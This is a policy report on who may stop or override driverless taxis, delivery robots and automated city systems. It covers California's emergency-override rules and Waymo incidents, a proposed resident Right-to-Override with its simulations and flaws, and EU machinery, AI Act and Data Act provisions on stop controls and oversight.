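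| Operating restriction | DMV | Immediate if there is an imminent hazard | Company can ask for a hearing |

The remote worker who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. This is more useful than a right only to stop the car, because the cars that obstructed firefighters in December had already stopped.

The summary in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" among the new requirements, but the statute requires this access only if the car already has such a system. A company could therefore build a taxi without a steering wheel or any other override, and crews would depend entirely on the company's remote staff. Overrides also need protection against impostors who could use them to hijack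 a car.

When an agency orders an area cleared, the company must send its cars the instruction within two minutes, but the cars may take much longer to leave, especially in gridlock. An agency that wants to issue such orders must first notify the company, which then has up to 30 business days to provide what the agency needs.

A notice of noncompliance resembles a traffic ticket without the fine. An officer who stops a car leaves the notice inside with its registration documents, and the company has to report it to the DMV. The department therefore relies on the company to hand over evidence against itself, although officers who issue a notice without stopping the car must send the DMV a copy. According to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman doesn't think a fine of a few hundred dollars would matter much to a big company, and he sees some merit in the view that keeping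 count of violations is enough. That depends on how the DMV uses the count, and the regulations don't specify how many notices should lead to a restriction.

Companies must also report every quarter on cars immobilised in a traffic lane, including how long each was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But a car counts as immobilised only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. Of the 1,593 long stops in December, the reports would have included only the 63 or so that ended in retrieval, and would have left out any other stop that held up a fire engine for ten minutes. The Public Utilities Commission's measure gives a much better picture of the problem because it counts every stop of two minutes or more that needs outside help.

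The companies influenced these rules. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the first draft went further than AB 1777 on emergency zones, and the department cut it back after objections on that ground. The department also changed its definitions of remote drivers and assistants after the industry commented that the proposed requirements did not match the industry's own standard.

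California has settled two questions for owners of driverless cars that 1X's pre-order terms leave open for NEO. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* forbids makers to let a customer's car drive itself on public roads until it has the latest safety and legal updates, so owners who refuse these can't keep using the self-driving system. Owners can refuse to share personal data that the car doesn't need for safe operation, and the maker can't deny them use of the car for refusing. This division seems reasonable because a missing safety update endangers other people, while refusing to share this data does not.

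### The first five months

Three days after the new powers took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic, blocked lanes and trapped shuttle buses carrying thousands of people home. Lurie, who had promoted Waymo when he took office, wrote to the state's transportation secretary at the end of July. News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to show before deployment that they could clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with the city and cope with surges in traffic.

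About two weeks later, the Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). The expansion will more than triple Waymo's service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco. Waymo had applied in January, so the commission was not responding to Lurie, but the approval shows that a mayor's objection has little legal force.

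The state did ban Waymo from freeways. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. The new phone line would have been little help, because a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 870 metres in the 30 seconds that the company has to answer.

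On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California after incidents in construction zones, calling the cars an imminent hazard. Similar incidents had occurred in May, and the department said the latest ones had come despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo pointed out that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but also suspended freeway rides in other states.

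This was a better response than the state could have made in 2023. The DMV acted in six days, limited its order to the roads where the danger was, and let the rest of the service continue. Under the old regulations, it would have had to negotiate with Waymo or suspend the whole permit.

Rain caused another stall on 18 November, when robotaxis blocked flooded junctions in San Francisco and Waymo paused its service there at around 11 a.m., according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo had also paused service in Atlanta earlier in the year after one of its cars drove into a flooded street. Before the next storm, Lurie announced that Waymo had agreed to stop its San Francisco service from Monday 23 November, according to St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026).

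That agreement was voluntary, and AB 1777 helps explain why Lurie needed it. The statute defines an emergency as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action". A forecast storm, or a fireworks show held on the same date every year, hardly fits this definition. City officials can close an area to robotaxis once a street has flooded, but apparently not the evening before.

### One state rule or a local veto

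San Francisco must receive written notice of the roads, days and hours on which a company's cars will operate, but it has no right to refuse them. Mahmood told the March hearing that the city "cannot regulate Waymo or any other autonomous vehicle company". State senator Dave Cortese, who represents much of Santa Clara County, has also objected to the lack of local control. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego transport officials called for more local control after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station.

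The best argument for local control is that the city was right in 2023, when it warned the state about blocked streets. The state approved the expansion anyway, and soon afterwards the DMV was negotiating a smaller Cruise fleet. Cities also bear much of the burden when taxis stall. Carroll complained that emergency crews had become "a default roadside assistance" for stalled Waymos. She may have overstated how often this happens, since the SFCTA confirms only two vehicles that crews moved themselves in December, but a fire crew can't respond to a fire while it is moving a taxi.

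The state can reply that Waymo's cars seem to prevent injuries. The company estimates that they have 94% fewer collisions causing serious injury than human drivers, and it told the San Francisco hearing that they have 88% fewer serious crashes in that city. If Waymo's own comparisons are even roughly right, a city that banned the cars would probably have more serious injuries. A ban would also affect people elsewhere, since trips cross city boundaries. Cities also disagree with one another. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that San Jose's mayor, Matt Mahan, urged regulators to let the service in.

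A local veto could also serve purposes other than safety. Trade unions made sure that public comment at the March hearing was almost entirely about drivers' jobs. Jobs are a legitimate political concern, but a council under such pressure might describe a ban that protects jobs as a safety measure.

Collision statistics don't settle the argument, because they leave out the harm San Francisco complains about most. If a robotaxi makes an ambulance 40 minutes late, they don't count the patient as a victim. The state can better judge whether the cars drive safely, since it can compare data from many cities and employ specialists. The city knows more about where its fire engines need to go and which streets will be full on the Fourth of July.

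A narrower local power would fit this difference. Cities could close particular streets to robotaxis, or limit their number there, for a few days around a planned event or forecast storm. They would have to publish their reasons, and the DMV could lift a closure that was really a permanent ban. This would modestly extend the existing emergency zones, and companies must already be able to receive and carry out emergency-zone orders.

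### Why emergency crews received powers that residents did not

Fire crews recorded their incidents with the cars, and their department could present those reports to the state as an institution. This gave them a political advantage over residents, who had complaints, videos and traffic cones.

There are also good practical reasons to limit these powers to emergency officials, who are identifiable, trained and answerable to an employer if they misuse them. Their direct line to the company would be less useful if everybody could call it. Waymo failed to answer 31 calls promptly in December. The ambulance might have waited even longer if thousands of drivers stuck behind Waymo's cars had been allowed to call the same number.

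It is usually easy to give many people the right to stop a robot, but a taxi in traffic is an exception, because an unnecessary stop can hold up a bus, or a fire engine several cars back. The cones worked as a protest because a stopped car is a nuisance, so any right for residents to pause automated systems in a city would have to take into account the harm a pause can do.

Residents can act indirectly by reporting a problem, since the DMV can demand information from a company after a credible report from the public, including one posted on a publicly accessible platform. This might eventually lead to a restriction, but it won't help someone whose driveway is blocked now. Companies could put a button on the outside of each car that lets people request that it pull out of the way if the road is clear, without involving remote staff. The car could stay put when moving would be dangerous, and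 pranksters would gain little by pressing the button.

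## A proposed right for residents to override automated city systems

California lets a firefighter order a driverless taxi out of the way, but a resident stuck behind one has no such power. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a procedure by which residents could get automated systems interrupted. Rashid Mushkani, a researcher at the Université de Montréal and the AI institute Mila, focuses on software that controls which customers lose power in a shortage, how warm a community centre is and when traffic lights change. Although these systems are not robots in the ordinary sense, they physically affect people who often have no say in how they run, as a delivery robot does when it blocks a pavement.

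Many safety standards and AI laws already require that someone be able to stop a system. Mushkani argues that none of them fully specifies who outside the operating organisation may stop it, on what evidence, and what the system should do instead.

### Three levels of override

| Level | Who decides | When | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator stop | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
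| 2. Municipal pause | Designated city official | A measure of harm passes its threshold | 72 hours |
| 3. Civic board hold | Standing board with community representation | Harm is material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

An engineer may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible, but must log the stop for later review. The official and the board must cite a *monitor* (a regularly updated measure of harm) that has passed an agreed threshold. A board hold also requires a public notice and a plan to fix the problem.

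The proposal's name is a little misleading, because residents can't override anything themselves. Anyone may file a request, and the official or the board then decides. This power is harder to misuse than direct interference, such as putting a traffic cone on a driverless taxi's bonnet to stop it, but it doesn't help someone who needs a response within a minute.

The most unusual monitor is the disparity ratio, which compares the harm to a designated group with the harm to everyone else:

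D = (h₁ / b₁) / (h₂ / b₂)

Here h₁ is the average harm to the group, such as the electricity it wanted but did not get, and b₁ is a baseline, such as all the electricity it wanted. h₂ and b₂ are the corresponding figures for everyone else. If power cuts deprive disabled customers of 10% of the electricity they wanted and other customers of 5%, D is 2. Mushkani's default threshold for D is 1.2.

The other monitors track the predicted rate of hazards (with a threshold of one per 10,000 hours), how long a group lacks access to something it needs (with a threshold of 30 minutes in 24 hours) and service quality (with a separate threshold for each service). Mushkani offers these numbers as illustrations and expects each city to set its own.

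When an override begins, the system switches to a fallback that engineers have tested in advance. Turning the system off would often be worse, as it is for a walking robot. Traffic lights follow a fixed timetable with a walk phase in every cycle and priority for buses. The heating keeps occupied rooms between 20 and 24°C. The electricity company rotates the power cuts, limits how much the cuts differ between groups, spares clinics and lifts, and stops using machine learning to distribute power.

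Mushkani's Deliberative Audit Method is meant to prepare people to use these powers. Before launch, engineers and community organisations agree on roles and fallbacks and work through scenarios. The software then runs in "shadow mode", producing decisions that nobody carries out, so the city can check the monitors. Operators and residents' groups rehearse an incident around a table, and the city publishes the thresholds when it approves the system. After launch, the city publishes the readings and reviews each incident without assigning blame. A rehearsal like this might have exposed the weakness of Waymo's emergency hotline before San Francisco's power cut.

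### What the simulations found

Mushkani tried the idea in three computer simulations, all using synthetic data. City staff and groups representing older people, disabled people and tenants in subsidised housing advised on the design. They supplied no operating records and did not endorse any of the thresholds.

| Simulation | Measure | Without override | With override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shortage | Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
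| Power shortage | Energy cut, protected customers | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| Power shortage | Energy cut, other customers | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| Heating | Hours of discomfort for older people | 2 | 0 |
| Heating | Energy used by the building | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Traffic lights | Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| Traffic lights | Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| Traffic lights | Mean deviation from planned bus intervals | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

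The power simulation covers a one-day electricity shortage, and the protected customers are those with medical or accessibility needs. The original controller minimised the cost of the cuts using weights that disadvantaged them, and the override distributed the same total of 76.51 MWh differently. Much of the improvement therefore comes from starting with an unfair controller.

In the heating simulation, a community centre turns its heating down at 8 p.m. although older people stay until 10. Staff override the schedule by reporting that the building is occupied, which raises energy use by 77 kWh, or 1.1%. The override is worth the extra energy, but a motion sensor might achieve the same result without any new rights.

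The traffic simulation uses a grid of 16 junctions, and the override begins when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive places exceeds 60 seconds. Vehicles lose an average of 6.0 seconds each, about 12% more delay than before. The simulated median pedestrian wait of 55.9 seconds is puzzling, because the fallback is supposed to limit a pedestrian's red light to 60 seconds, so people arriving at random should have a median wait of at most 30 seconds. Perhaps the figure is a total for several crossings, or the simulation left out the limit.

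The simulations suggest that a fallback can be fairer without sacrificing much. They are a poor guide to how the Right-to-Override would work in a real city, because they don't model residents filing requests, officials weighing them or a board debating them. If an official had taken two days to decide, the simulated power shortage would already have ended.

### Where the burden went

A disparity ratio of 1 means that both groups lose the same share of their electricity. At 0.69, the protected customers lose a smaller share than the others. The published figures imply that the other customers want about three times as much electricity, so cutting both groups by the same share would have taken roughly 19 MWh from the protected group and 57 MWh from the rest. The override went further than equalizing the shares, and the other customers' losses more than doubled. From their side, the ratio is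 1/0.69, or 1.45, which is over Mushkani's own threshold of 1.2.

There is a good case for favouring the protected group, since a power cut can stop a breathing machine in one home and only interrupt cooking in another. But the city should decide openly how much extra burden the others should bear, which it could do by setting a lower limit for D as well as an upper one.

Mushkani also offers a mathematical guarantee, or lemma, that if the fallback keeps the designated group's rate of harm within 1.2 times everyone else's at each moment, the disparity ratio over any longer period will also stay within 1.2. This protects only the designated group, because it puts no limit on the harm to everyone else.

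The lemma is also false in general. Suppose that in one hour the designated group and the others each want 10 units of electricity and lose 5. In the next hour the designated group wants 2 units, the others want 18, and nobody loses any. The fallback has met its condition in both hours, but over the two hours the designated group has lost 5 of 12 units and the others 5 of 28, so D is 2.33. The proof treats a sum of hourly ratios as a ratio of totals, which is safe if the two groups' demand rises and falls in proportion. Real demand often doesn't, since a clinic and a block of flats, for example, are busy at different times.

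Engineers could repair this by making the fallback check the running total. Whether the outcome seems fair also depends heavily on the period chosen, because few people would call it unfair that both groups lost half their electricity during the shortage. A city should fix the period in advance, because picking it after seeing the data could let the city make many policies pass or fail.

### Who sets the thresholds and who sits on the board

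Whoever sets the thresholds largely determines how often anyone can use the override. Mushkani leaves the thresholds to local deliberation, and requires community representation on the board but doesn't describe how a city should choose the board's members.

Asking for volunteers would probably give the city an unrepresentative board. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) covers more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 Californian municipalities. The participants were older than registered voters, more likely to be white and to own homes, and less likely to be women. Einstein, Palmer and Glick found in *Who Participates in Local Government?* that people who took part in meetings about housing developments were also unrepresentative, and that they overwhelmingly opposed new housing. A board drawn from the same people might be too ready to block automated systems.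 Choosing members by lottery and paying them would help, with some seats reserved for the people a system is most likely to harm.

Relying on residents' requests would cause a similar problem. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) gives evidence that residents report similar problems to their city at different rates. Monitors that don't depend on complaints would therefore be fairer to districts where people seldom complain.

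Whether a board could abuse a 30-day hold depends mainly on the fallback. If the simulation is right, running traffic lights on a fixed timetable for a month would delay drivers by a few seconds at a time. But a company whose service stopped completely could lose a month's income, which a competitor or hostile neighbours might want. Mushkani acknowledges that a real scheme would have to prevent "strategic overrides" but sets no limit on renewals, and twelve consecutive holds would amount to a ban of almost a year. A board could instead be allowed one renewal, if it had new evidence, before the matter went to the elected council.

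### Twenty delivery robots in one district

Pavement delivery robots are a good test for the scheme because they affect many people who never ordered from them. Serve Robotics has 2,000 of them in American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). The robots do most of their work autonomously, and a remote pilot or a "robot wrangler" on the street helps when they get stuck.

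In a hypothetical example created for this report, not taken from Mushkani's proposal, one company runs twenty robots for 12 hours a day in a single district, and the city wants to give residents some power over them.

The city first needs to define a safe state for overridden robots, and a full stop is a bad one. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) describes how a Serve robot in West Hollywood repeatedly got in the way of Mark Chaney's mobility scooter and then braked, so that the scooter hit it. Serve said that a full stop near a pedestrian was the robot's "fail-safe state". Stopping a whole fleet could block entire pavements, as several robots did in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026).

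In this scheme, a robot told to stop would finish crossing the road, pull over where a wheelchair can pass, and wait. The Los Angeles transport department's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) lists places where robots may not wait, including corners, bus stops and kerb ramps, the slopes that let wheelchairs on and off the pavement.

During a longer pause, the robots would keep delivering, but a remote worker would have to approve each road crossing. If every robot crossed six roads an hour and each approval took a minute, the approvals would take 120 minutes of work an hour. Two workers would have no time to spare, so the company should have three.

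The city would use four monitors:

- *Blocked access.* The threshold is Mushkani's default of 30 minutes in 24 hours, counted separately for each ramp or narrow stretch of pavement. Los Angeles gives companies two hours to deal with a badly parked or broken robot after the city reports it, which is too long for somebody who can't get past.
- *Disparity.* The city compares how often robots block wheelchair users with how often they block other pedestrians, and acts if the ratio reaches 1.2 over a month. A daily ratio would jump about, because few wheelchair users pass each day. Human observers should do the counting, since filming people to classify them raises privacy problems. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* reports two class actions over biometric data, though both companies deny the claims.
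- *Collisions.* Any crash that injures someone or breaks glass leads to a review.
- *Forced yielding.* In the fieldwork for *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), pedestrians typically stepped aside while the robots kept going. The robots used horns and voice messages almost only on people, and quietly drove around dogs and signs. The city therefore counts these signals and acts if they double from the level in the trial period.

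Mushkani's default hazard rate would be far too lenient for collisions. After a Coco Robotics robot shattered a Chicago bus shelter, the company said it was the first such crash in more than a million miles, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. At about 5 miles per hour, a million miles takes 200,000 hours, so Coco's crash rate is around one-twentieth of the default. If the default applied to each robot, this fleet could break a shelter about every six weeks without exceeding it. A much lower rate would be hard to measure, because at Coco's rate the fleet would go more than two years between such crashes. Reviewing every serious collision avoids both problems.

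| Who may act | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any passer-by | Makes one robot move aside | One or two minutes |
| Remote pilot or wrangler (Level 1) | Stops or reroutes one robot or the whole fleet | 4 hours |
| Duty officer in the city's transport department (Level 2) | Orders the fallback after a monitor passes its threshold | 72 hours |
| Board of nine residents chosen by lottery, three of them with impaired mobility or sight (Level 3) | Extends the fallback or closes certain streets to the robots, with six votes | 30 days, renewable once |

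The passer-by's power is an addition to Mushkani's three levels. Granting it would do little harm, because a prankster would only delay a lunch delivery by a minute or two.

### One complaint, from the kerb to the board

A complaint from 2019 shows how these powers would work together. That October, Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue when a Starship Technologies robot waited on the kerb ramp and trapped her in the road. The university paused its trial of the robots less than two hours after she described this on Twitter, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*. Starship apologised and blamed a mapping error at that junction. Soloff's *Ableist memes aren't funny* adds that the company later reviewed the footage and concluded that Ackerman had been able to get around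 the robot. The robots then returned.

Suppose the same thing happens in the illustrated district at ten past twelve on a Monday. The woman in the wheelchair tells the robot to move, and it backs off the ramp. The command has to work by voice, because some wheelchair users can't reach down to a robot. Heather Tomko, another wheelchair user at the university, made this point about ordering food from the robots.

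Her command also sends the robot's log and a minute of footage to the company and the city. The remote pilot sees that the map has a waiting point on the ramp and uses Level 1 to route all twenty robots around the junction for four hours.

That afternoon the city's duty officer checks the logs. Robots have waited on the ramp 41 times in 24 hours, for an average of 50 seconds. The total of 34 minutes exceeds the threshold, so the officer orders a Level 2 pause, during which remote workers approve every crossing in the district. The company corrects its map on Tuesday. On Wednesday two wheelchair users test the junction with the officer, who ends the pause a day early.

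The company might argue, as Starship did, that the woman could have got around the robot. That would not change the decision, because the threshold is based on how long the ramp was blocked, which the city can check in its own copy of the log. If robots blocked other ramps in the following weeks, the officer would refer the matter to the board, which could close the affected streets to the robots until the company had checked every crossing on its map.

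The University of Pittsburgh paused the whole trial the same day, which was a stronger response than this scheme would give. But the university was a partner in the trial, and Ackerman's posts had gone viral. The scheme's response would not depend on how many followers a person had.

The board should not decide whether the robots belong in the district at all. According to CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East*, nearly 84% of more than 750 responses to a Chicago alderman's survey about expanding the city's robot trial strongly opposed sharing the pavements with the robots, and the operator Coco said it would stay within its existing area. The survey worked as an informal veto, but respondents chose to take part, so the result may exaggerate the opposition.

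In Glendale, California, the mayor opposed delivery robots partly because they discourage people from going out to pick up a meal. That is a legitimate political objection, but no monitor could measure it. Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program* reports that the council voted 3 to 2 in July 2026 for a regulated trial instead of a moratorium. Serve told the council that it had made 20,000 deliveries there since January 2025, or about 1,100 a month, so even a 30-day ban would affect many customers and restaurants.

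An elected council can weigh such losses against the objections and answer for the result. Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* reports that Glendale's trial, adopted in September, allows two companies to run 30 robots each and lets the city cancel their agreements for "convenience" with 30 days' notice. Chicago's trial ends in May 2027 unless its council extends it, and more than 4,600 people have signed a petition to pause it before then.

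## European Union law on stopping, overseeing and renting machines

Mushkani argues that existing laws do not fully specify who outside an organisation may stop its automated systems. European Union law largely supports this claim. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the Data Act gives people access to the data that their connected products generate. Both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act leave it mainly to whoever runs a robot to stop it, and do little for bystanders.

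The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Data Act: users' rights to data |
| 12 September 2026 | Data Act: makers must design new connected products to give users access |
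| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: oversight rules for sensitive uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | Machinery Regulation: added requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight |

### Stop controls, and the gap for walking robots

The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 20 January 2027. It already requires emergency stops but has no rules on supervising autonomous mobile machines. The new regulation excludes cars, so it does not cover driverless taxis. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if certain EU rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them. A maker could try to describe a home robot such as NEO as an appliance, but this would be harder with a humanoid built for hotels or care homes.

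The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and stopping must take priority over starting. The machine generally also needs an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly, under much the same rules as in the ISO standard for emergency stops. The maker may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to the motors concerned, which would make a two-legged robot fall. However, the regulation also allows an "operational stop", in which the power stays on and the machine monitors and maintains its stopped condition, so the robot could stay balanced.

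These rules do not apply to a mobile machine's travel, so on a humanoid they would cover a swinging arm but not walking. The driver of a self-propelled machine, including a remote driver, must be able to slow it down and stop it. A remotely controlled machine must also stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part or if an expected signal does not arrive in time. An autonomous machine must either work inside a guarded area or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles that could make its movements dangerous. A humanoid that walks autonomously may have no driver, so the regulation does not clearly require a button that lets someone nearby stop it walking.

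A machine must also be stable enough not to fall over, and a power failure must not create a hazard. A biped whose battery fails can hardly meet either requirement. Where the state of the art makes a requirement unattainable, the maker has to come as close to it as possible. This flexibility will probably let bipeds onto the market, but a lot will then depend on each maker's risk assessment.

If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. EU law therefore already treats the power to stop a machine, but not the power to command it, as safe for many people to share. A care home could, for example, have a stop button at each end of a corridor while only one person steers the robot.

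The regulation calls people near a machine "exposed persons". Makers must protect them but rarely have to give them any controls. One rule comes close to giving them a veto. If a machine can start while somebody is in the danger zone, and the operator can't check that the zone is empty, the machine must first give a warning that leaves people time to get out or prevent the start. For mobile machines, this rule applies only to reversing.

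National governments can't keep a compliant machine off the market for reasons the regulation covers, but they may make rules on how people use it. A country could probably require a trained attendant beside every rented humanoid, but would have trouble requiring makers to add a spoken stop command. Exhibitors at trade fairs may show robots that do not comply if they post a sign making this clear and protect the audience during demonstrations.

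### The remote supervisor

Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that lets a *supervisor* watch it from a distance. The supervisor can use this function only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movements and surroundings, directly or through cameras. The machine can't operate while the function is off, and it must perform its own safety functions even when carrying out the supervisor's orders.

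The supervisor's role is narrower than that of Waymo's remote assistants in California, who can also give a car a new goal. A careless or malicious supervisor is less dangerous as a result, because they can't use the supervisory function to send a humanoid on errands or make it follow somebody. A maker may also offer full teleoperation, but the person steering then counts as a driver, and the machine must accept signals only from the intended control units.

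The Machinery Regulation does not limit how many machines one person may supervise or require any particular training. It requires the supervisory function to be active, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone is paying attention. A company could assign one person to supervise the machines in fifty care homes. In a power cut, all the machines could need help at once, as happened to Waymo's vehicles.

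### Protection against corrupted software

Makers must protect safety-critical software against accidental or deliberate corruption. Connecting another device, including a remote one, to the robot must not create a hazard. The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks where the risk warrants it. The robot must be able to show at any time which safety-relevant software it is running, and must collect evidence of every change to its software, legitimate or not.

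Under these rules, the maker's official updates also leave a trace, just as an intruder's would, so an inspector can later establish what changed and when. But the rules do not let a renter refuse an update, nor do they require the maker to ask first.

Rental firms that write their own routines for robots, as some in China do, would face stricter limits in the EU. The machine must prevent changes to its settings that could create a hazard, whether made by an operator or by the machine itself as it learns. A firm may take on the maker's legal duties if it modifies a robot in a way the maker did not plan and the change creates a hazard that requires new protective measures. Adding a high kick could meet this test, though adding a hand wave probably would not.

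The machine's log of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. Robots with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on their software's safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. Both requirements exist only to let national authorities check, on a reasoned request, whether the machine complies. The regulation gives an injured visitor no right to the records. China's proposed identity codes for humanoids have the same weakness.

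### Who must oversee a robot's AI

*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and resist the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to override its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This should rule out a stop that makes a walking robot fall over.

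The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a *deployer*, anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows that the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. A care home is therefore a deployer, but a family with a NEO is not. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The overseers do not have to be in the same building as the robot. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

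Article 26 gives employees more protection than other bystanders, because an employer must tell them and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. It does not give employees or care-home residents a right to stop such a system.

However, Article 26 may never apply to most robots. An AI system can count as high-risk because of its use, such as recognising emotions, or because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment. The original act would have applied both articles to high-risk AI in machinery from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved machinery to a list of sectors in which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

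The new requirements must reflect Article 14, along with rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26. Makers will have to make oversight possible, but the omnibus does not ensure that a hotel or care home appoints anyone competent to do it. This has some logic, because the Machinery Regulation is mainly about design and other laws govern how employers use machines, but a stop button is much less useful if the staff on duty don't know when to press it.

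The change spares makers from applying two overlapping laws to one machine. Eurogip, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a manufacturer should in principle need only one conformity assessment, but that the actual effect will depend on what the Commission writes. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, KAN, a German occupational safety commission, describes the amendment as a late addition that was contentious for a long time.

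Makers may also disagree with regulators about which robots count as high-risk. The omnibus treats software as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it only adds convenience or efficiency, so balancing software should qualify. But the Machinery Regulation's list of products needing a stricter assessment refers to machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. The stop controllers that researchers trained for the Unitree G1 finish learning before the robot uses them. A maker could argue that such a controller no longer evolves, and so avoid both the outside check and the high-risk label.

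### What a renter can learn from a robot's data

The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, is much more generous to renters. It defines a *user* as a person or organisation that owns a connected product, has a temporary contractual right to use one, or receives related services. Someone who leases or subscribes to a robot therefore has rights to its data, and the leasing company may also be a user.

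Before signing, the renter must receive information about what data the product generates, where it stores them and how to retrieve them. During the rental, the renter can ask for readily available data, free of charge and, where feasible, in real time. The renter can also have the data sent to someone else, such as an independent repairer. The company holding the data may use non-personal data only under a contract with the user.

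In the Hunan dispute over a stiff arm joint, such rights could have let either side show the joint's readings to an engineer of its choice. However, companies can protect trade secrets and restrict access that would seriously endanger people's safety, and the Data Act generally does not cover information that their software derives from the raw data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed another ground for withholding trade secrets, without changing who counts as a user.

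A right to a robot's data does not include a right to control its movements. A care home could download a record of every step its robot took and still have no power to stop the robot, refuse an update or prevent the maker from suspending the service. The data may later help show in court that somebody should have stopped the robot before it fell on a person, but they come too late to prevent the injury.

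Bystanders are not users, so the Data Act gives them no access. If the robot has filmed them, they can ask for their personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR also restricts what a renter can obtain about other people. For example, a care home needs a legal basis before the company can give it recordings of residents.

### The 2017 call for kill switches

In February 2017 the European Parliament proposed a more general stop right in a resolution on robots, adopted by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. A draft licence for designers, annexed to the resolution, called for built-in kill switches, according to the Dutch technology site Tweakers. The resolution did not explain how or under what conditions the switches should work. It also suggested compulsory insurance for certain robots, a compensation fund and, in the long term, a special legal personality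 for the most advanced robots.

The Commission did not have to follow Parliament's recommendations, but had to give reasons if it rejected them. It never made the designers' licence binding, and robots did not become legal persons. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, later required a stop procedure, but only for high-risk AI. Parliament's proposed kill switch would have changed little for ordinary machines, since the Machinery Directive already required emergency stops. It would have been new for many other AI systems. However, the proposal had no rules on who could use the switch, so it gave the public no power over those systems.

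### Could a law on scanning messages reach robots?

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse online. Critics nicknamed it Chat Control. In *From Chat Control to Robot Control*, Akalin and Giaretta (2026), two researchers in Sweden, argue that the law could turn companion robots into informants. They worry that the state could gain too much power over robots.

They argue that the proposal covers telepresence robots because it applies to publicly available services that let people exchange information directly over a network. At a school in Edsbyn, Sweden, pupils who can't attend use a small robot, AV1, to take part in lessons. More than 1,600 of these robots were active in Europe by December 2021. Even a robot that does not connect people might come under the proposal's rules for hosting companies, for example if it stores a patient's video message to a caregiver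 in the cloud.

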